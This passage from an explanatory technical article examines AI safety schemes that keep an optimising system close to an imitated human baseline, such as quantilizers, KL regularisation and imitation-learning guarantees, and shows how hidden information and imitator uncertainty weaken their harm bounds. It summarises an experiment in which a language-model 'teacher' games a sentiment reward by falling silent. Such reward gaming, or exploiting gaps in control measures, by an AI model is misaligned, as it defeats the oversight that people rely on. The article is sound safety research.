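A direct test of self-delusion would compare the probability a model assigns to an answer before and after it has written that answer as a guess, much as the padlock experiment did. None of these experiments makes this comparison in a full-scale language model, so they don't show what share of false statements comes from self-delusion. Many false statements have other causes, such as errors in the training text. Kang and colleagues also note that models invent more when asked about things that rarely appear in their training data.

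### Rewards, searches and corrections

Reinforcement learning can reduce both self-delusion and overconfident first answers. During training, the model's own words are part of the history, so it gets less reward when it relies on a wrong guess. Gao points out that a consistently overconfident agent also gets less reward. In this respect the training resembles counterfactual teaching, except that the model receives a reward instead of the demonstrator's answer.

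The reward has to be lower for a wrong answer than for an admission of ignorance. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when "I don't know" also scored −3, and abstained when it scored 0. An answer with probability p of being right earns 5p − 3 on average, so when abstaining scores 0, answering scores better only if p is above 60%.

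Often another model assigns the reward, and it may not have learned the facts either. Kang and colleagues trained one such reward model on data in which every unfamiliar statement was true, and it then tended to rate new unfamiliar statements as true even when they were false. Training a language model with it would reward inventing things.

Where a model can check its answers, the measured improvement is large. Tsui found that reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot, meaning that they corrected errors in their own replies almost as often as the same errors in a user's message, or more often. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which learned from the written reasoning of a stronger model, correctly answered 91.6% of school maths problems after an error in its own reply and 88.9% after the same error in the user's message. Such reasoning contains the false starts and corrections that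 people usually delete, so a model can learn to recover from errors by imitating it.

A search tool can supply the missing fact. Once the model has found the paper's title page, its guess about Maxwell hardly matters. But finished text rarely shows anyone looking things up, so imitation alone gives a model few examples of when to search. Rewarding correct answers can teach the model when to search, if searching leads to more correct answers than guessing.

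A user's correction is weaker evidence than a title page. In the example with Maxwell and Kelvin, a self-deluded model would still assign Maxwell a probability of 54% after two independent corrections. A third would lower this to 23%, unless the model had repeated its first answer in the meantime and counted the repetition as further evidence.

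## What follows for AI safety schemes that use imitated humans as a baseline?

Several proposals for safer AI let a system pursue a goal but keep it close to ordinary human behaviour, called the base distribution. Nobody can consult a person about every action, so these schemes usually use an imitator instead. Any information the imitator lacks then affects the safety of the whole scheme.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a system of this kind, the quantilizer, in 2016. It ranks the possible actions by expected score and draws one at random from the best fraction q of the base distribution. With q = 0.1, it draws from the top tenth. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the property that makes this useful. If D(a) is the probability of an action under the base distribution, the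 quantilizer chooses that action with probability

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Multiplying both sides by the action's expected cost c(a), which must not be negative, and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a).

The expected cost is therefore at most the base distribution's expected cost divided by q. The designers don't have to define the cost or even know what it is, as long as the base distribution rarely incurs it. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises the proposal, quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected scores.

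KL regularisation is a similar method, common in the training of language models. The system earns a score r but pays a penalty for its KL divergence from an imitator π₀, which is the average of ln(π(a) / π₀(a)) over the actions that the system's own policy π takes. Korbak, Perez and Buckley, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), show that the best policy under this objective is the imitator's, reweighted by the score:

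π*(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(r(a) / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. As Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out, an outcome that is impossible under the base policy stays impossible under any policy with a finite divergence from it.

### The limit depends on the imitator's harm, not the human's

Both guarantees refer to the deployed imitator, not to the human it copied. In a hypothetical example, a warning sounds in 10% of cases, but the recording leaves it out. Proceeding despite the warning always causes harm. The human proceeds only when there is no warning, and so never causes harm.

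A perfectly calibrated imitator that can't hear the warning proceeds 90% of the time, whether or not there is one. It causes harm in 0.9 · 0.1 = 9% of cases. Suppose proceeding scores higher than stopping. The top tenth of the imitator's behaviour then consists entirely of proceeding, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always proceeds and causes harm in 10% of cases. Its guarantee holds, because 10% is below the limit of 9% / 0.1 = 90%. But someone who used the human's harm rate instead of the imitator's would have calculated a limit of 0 / 0.1 = 0.

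The result can be much worse if the human usually stops. Suppose proceeding is safe only after an unrecorded all-clear, which comes in 10% of cases, and the human proceeds only then. The imitator again causes harm in 9% of cases (0.1 · 0.9), but the quantilizer now causes harm in 90%, which is its limit. The table also includes a KL-regularised system with β = 1, for which proceeding scores one point more than stopping.

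| Who acts | Proceeds (warning in 10% of cases) | Causes harm | Proceeds (all-clear in 10% of cases) | Causes harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Imitator | 90% | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| KL-regularised system | 96.1% | 9.6% | 23.2% | 20.9% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 100% | 10% | 100% | 90% |

A tight KL budget would not prevent the harm in the case with the warning. A policy that always proceeds has a divergence from the imitator of only ln(1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.105 nats. The human never proceeds after a warning, so that policy and the imitator both have infinite divergence from the human's policy given the warning.

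Small risks also add up. Over 20 independent decisions with the hidden warning, the human causes no harm, while the imitator has an 85% chance of causing harm at least once.

Selecting from the human's recordings instead of the imitator's behaviour doesn't avoid this problem. Carey built quantilizers by ranking human demonstrations by score and cloning only the best ones. In the warning example, the best tenth of the recordings would all show someone proceeding safely, so a clone trained on them would always proceed. Carey also cautions that the guarantee applies to the exact distribution, which a trained system only approximates. In three simulated tasks, the quantilizers outperformed systems that maximised a flawed score. But only one quantilizer, with q = 0.01 in a hopping task, did substantially better than plain imitation, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse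 than plain imitation.

A system that learns from humans who behave safely may not behave safely itself. In one set of tests in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), the human demonstrators had a safety cost of zero, while five methods that learned from demonstrations had average costs between 34 and 63. Either missing information or ordinary imitation errors could explain this difference.

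### Why held-out demonstrations do not reveal the harm

In the warning example, the imitator would pass the usual test on held-out demonstrations. The human proceeds in 90% of the new recordings, as predicted, and every recorded decision to proceed ends well.

As with the people at a fork in the road, we can't tell from the recordings whether the human stops because of a warning or on a whim. If the human stops on a whim, the imitator would be harmless.

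Running the imitator silently alongside a person wouldn't show whether the person had a good reason to stop, either. In 9% of all cases, the person would stop and the imitator would choose to proceed, whether the person had heard a warning or acted on a whim. It would help to ask the person why they stopped and to find out what would have happened if they had gone on.

The most informative test is to let the imitator act where warnings occur at their natural rate and mistakes do no lasting damage. If the imitator causes harm in 9% of cases, 32 trials give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the warning comes once in 10,000 decisions, the same confidence takes about 30,000 trials. A simulator can run that many, but they test for the danger only if the simulator's designers know about it and include it.

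Assigning cases at random to the human and the imitator makes the test more precise. Both then face the same mix of warnings, and testers can compare outcomes after the same recorded situation and action. In the example, proceeding leads to harm 0% of the time for the human and 10% for the imitator. An imitator that only chose the wrong action too often would not produce this gap, so the gap is evidence that the human acted on something unrecorded.

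The optimised system needs its own test, because it can be far more dangerous than the imitator it started from, as in the all-clear example. For a quantilizer, the imitator's measured rate of harm does give a valid upper limit, but keeping that limit low often requires a very safe imitator. To guarantee that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes harm in less than 1% of cases, the imitator must cause harm in less than 0.1%, and establishing that with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

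In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), an agent learns by trial and error but hands control permanently to a known policy before its expected total cost can exceed a limit. To decide when to hand over, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the known policy's cost from that point on. If the known policy is an imitator, this must be an estimate of the imitator's cost. If the agent used the human's cost of zero instead, it would treat the imitator as a safe fallback even though it causes harm in 9% of cases.

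### What imitation guarantees assume about observation

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives the most general formal guarantee for imitation. Its imitator weights many possible models of the human by how well each has predicted the human's choices. At each step, it keeps the models with enough weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the human to act with the remaining probability.

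For example, if one model gives proceeding a probability of 88% and another gives it 92%, the imitator proceeds with probability 88%, stops with probability 8% and asks with probability 4%. As the models' probabilities get closer, it asks less often.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the human in control, its probability is also limited when the imitator acts. In the extreme case, the imitator almost never causes something that the human would never cause. The proof assumes that the true model of the human is among the candidates, which they accept is often unrealistic. This assumption can still hold for a human with hidden information, because a model only has to give the right probabilities for the recorded history, such as the 90% chance of proceeding in the example.

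The proof also requires what they call fairness, which has two parts. The effects of an action must not depend on whether the human or the imitator chose it, and the human's next action must not depend on who chose the earlier ones. The hidden warning violates the first part:

P(harm | the human proceeds) = 0, but P(harm | the imitator proceeds) = 0.1.

Only the human's decision to proceed is evidence that there was no warning. The proof that the imitator's predictions converge on the human's choices does not require fairness, so even an imitator that predicts those choices perfectly may carry no guarantee about harm.

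A private state can violate the second part of fairness. In the earlier button example, a person who takes over after the imitator has pressed four times may not share the plan those presses seemed to follow. What they do next then depends on whether they made the earlier presses themselves.

Even in a fair setting, the limit on harm is extremely loose. With the parameters of a toy example in the paper, it falls below 100% only for events that the human would cause with a probability of less than e^(−10¹⁶), so in practice it covers only things the human would never do. A simulated imitator that chose restaurants for a travel agency's demanding clients did much better than this limit guarantees. Across 20 runs, it lost no clients and asked for help on an average of about 487 of 32,768 steps.

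### An imitator's uncertainty as a loophole

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues found that KL regularisation can fail even when nothing is hidden from the imitator. Training ensures that the imitator gives enough probability to whatever the human does, which makes its divergence from the human small in one direction. But the imitator may also give a little probability to things the human would never do, and a system that maximises a score can exploit this.

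The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the human's behaviour and gives shorter ones more weight. Suppose a simple event occurs for the first time. One explanation is that the human behaves normally until this event and pursues the reward afterwards. No past data contradict it. If the extra rule takes Δ bits to write down, the altered explanation has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original, so a system can switch to pursuing the reward while diverging from the imitator by at most about Δ bits. More training data help very little, because simple new events keep occurring.

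An experiment with the language model Mixtral tested part of this argument. One copy played a teacher and another a student, and the teacher's reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. When GPT-3.5 compared these conversations with ones by the original model, it preferred the original 88.7% of the time. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher was silent less often, but GPT-3.5 still preferred the original 84.7% of the time.

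A budget of 10 nats lets a system always do something that the imitator does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent in this way even that often, so the system's behaviour probably differed more from people's than from the imitator's. The theorem also assumes that high scores generally require simple behaviour, which the experiment doesn't show.

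One proposed remedy is to use the cautious imitator by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda as the baseline. This imitator never gives an action more probability than the true model of the human does, as long as that model stays among those it considers. If a policy's KL divergence from the imitator is within a given budget, its KL divergence from the human is then within the same budget. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of this imitator.

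The remedy fixes the problem caused by uncertainty about the human, but not the one caused by the hidden warning. The "human" in the theorem is still a policy that depends only on the recorded history, and it proceeds 90% of the time. Even if the imitator knows the human's habits perfectly, a policy of always proceeding has a KL divergence of only 0.105 nats from the "human" policy.

### When can an imitator leave the decision to a person?

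Private states do not cause this kind of harm. If the human stops on a whim, a perfect imitator causes no harm, and the limit on the quantilizer's harm is 0 / 0.1 = 0. Some world-linked states are also harmless, because the rest of the recording lets the imitator match the human's outcomes. In the remaining cases, the imitator can hand the decision to someone who has the missing information.

An imitator has to recognise that it should ask the human before it can do so. The cautious imitator asks when its models of the human disagree. In the warning example, the models all end up agreeing that the human proceeds 90% of the time, so the imitator stops asking even though the danger remains.

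Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use unfamiliarity as the signal instead. Their agent takes an action only if it has seen a mentor take that action in a similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor what to do. They prove that its average performance approaches the mentor's, and that it asks less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreversible. The proof assumes that an action the mentor chose in one situation is about as safe in a similar one.

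A hidden warning violates this assumption even when two situations look identical. Once the mentor has proceeded in a situation, the agent treats proceeding there as familiar. It still occasionally asks the mentor at random, but only to improve its later choices. If it keeps proceeding, it causes harm in 10% of cases, and its average performance never catches up with the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues say that full observability is a limiting assumption that future work could relax.

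An imitator could also ask a person whenever people have acted differently in situations that look the same. This would catch the warning in the example, but the imitator would also ask about every choice that varies only by whim. It would still miss rare warnings, because someone who stops once in 10,000 decisions appears to do the same thing every time.

Even an imitator that knows a warning is possible can't tell which cases have one, so if it hands over a fraction d of its decisions to a person, it causes harm in 0.09 · (1 − d) of all cases. To bring this below 1%, it has to hand over about 89% of them. Asking a person therefore saves little work unless the imitator gets some clue to the warning, and a microphone might then be a better solution.

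The person must also know about the warning when the imitator asks, and someone who sees only the imitator's camera images would not. A supervisor on the spot can hear the warning and stop the machine. These interventions provide information that ordinary demonstrations lack, because they come after the machine's own actions.

*GAINS* (2026) describes a method for learning from such interventions, even inconsistent ones. The robot compares several possible actions and favours those whose worst outcomes are least bad, which makes interventions and safety violations less likely. In the warning example, a robot trained this way could learn that the supervisor sometimes steps in when it proceeds, and so it could stop every time. That would prevent the harm, but the robot would also stop in the 90% of cases in which the human could safely have gone ahead.
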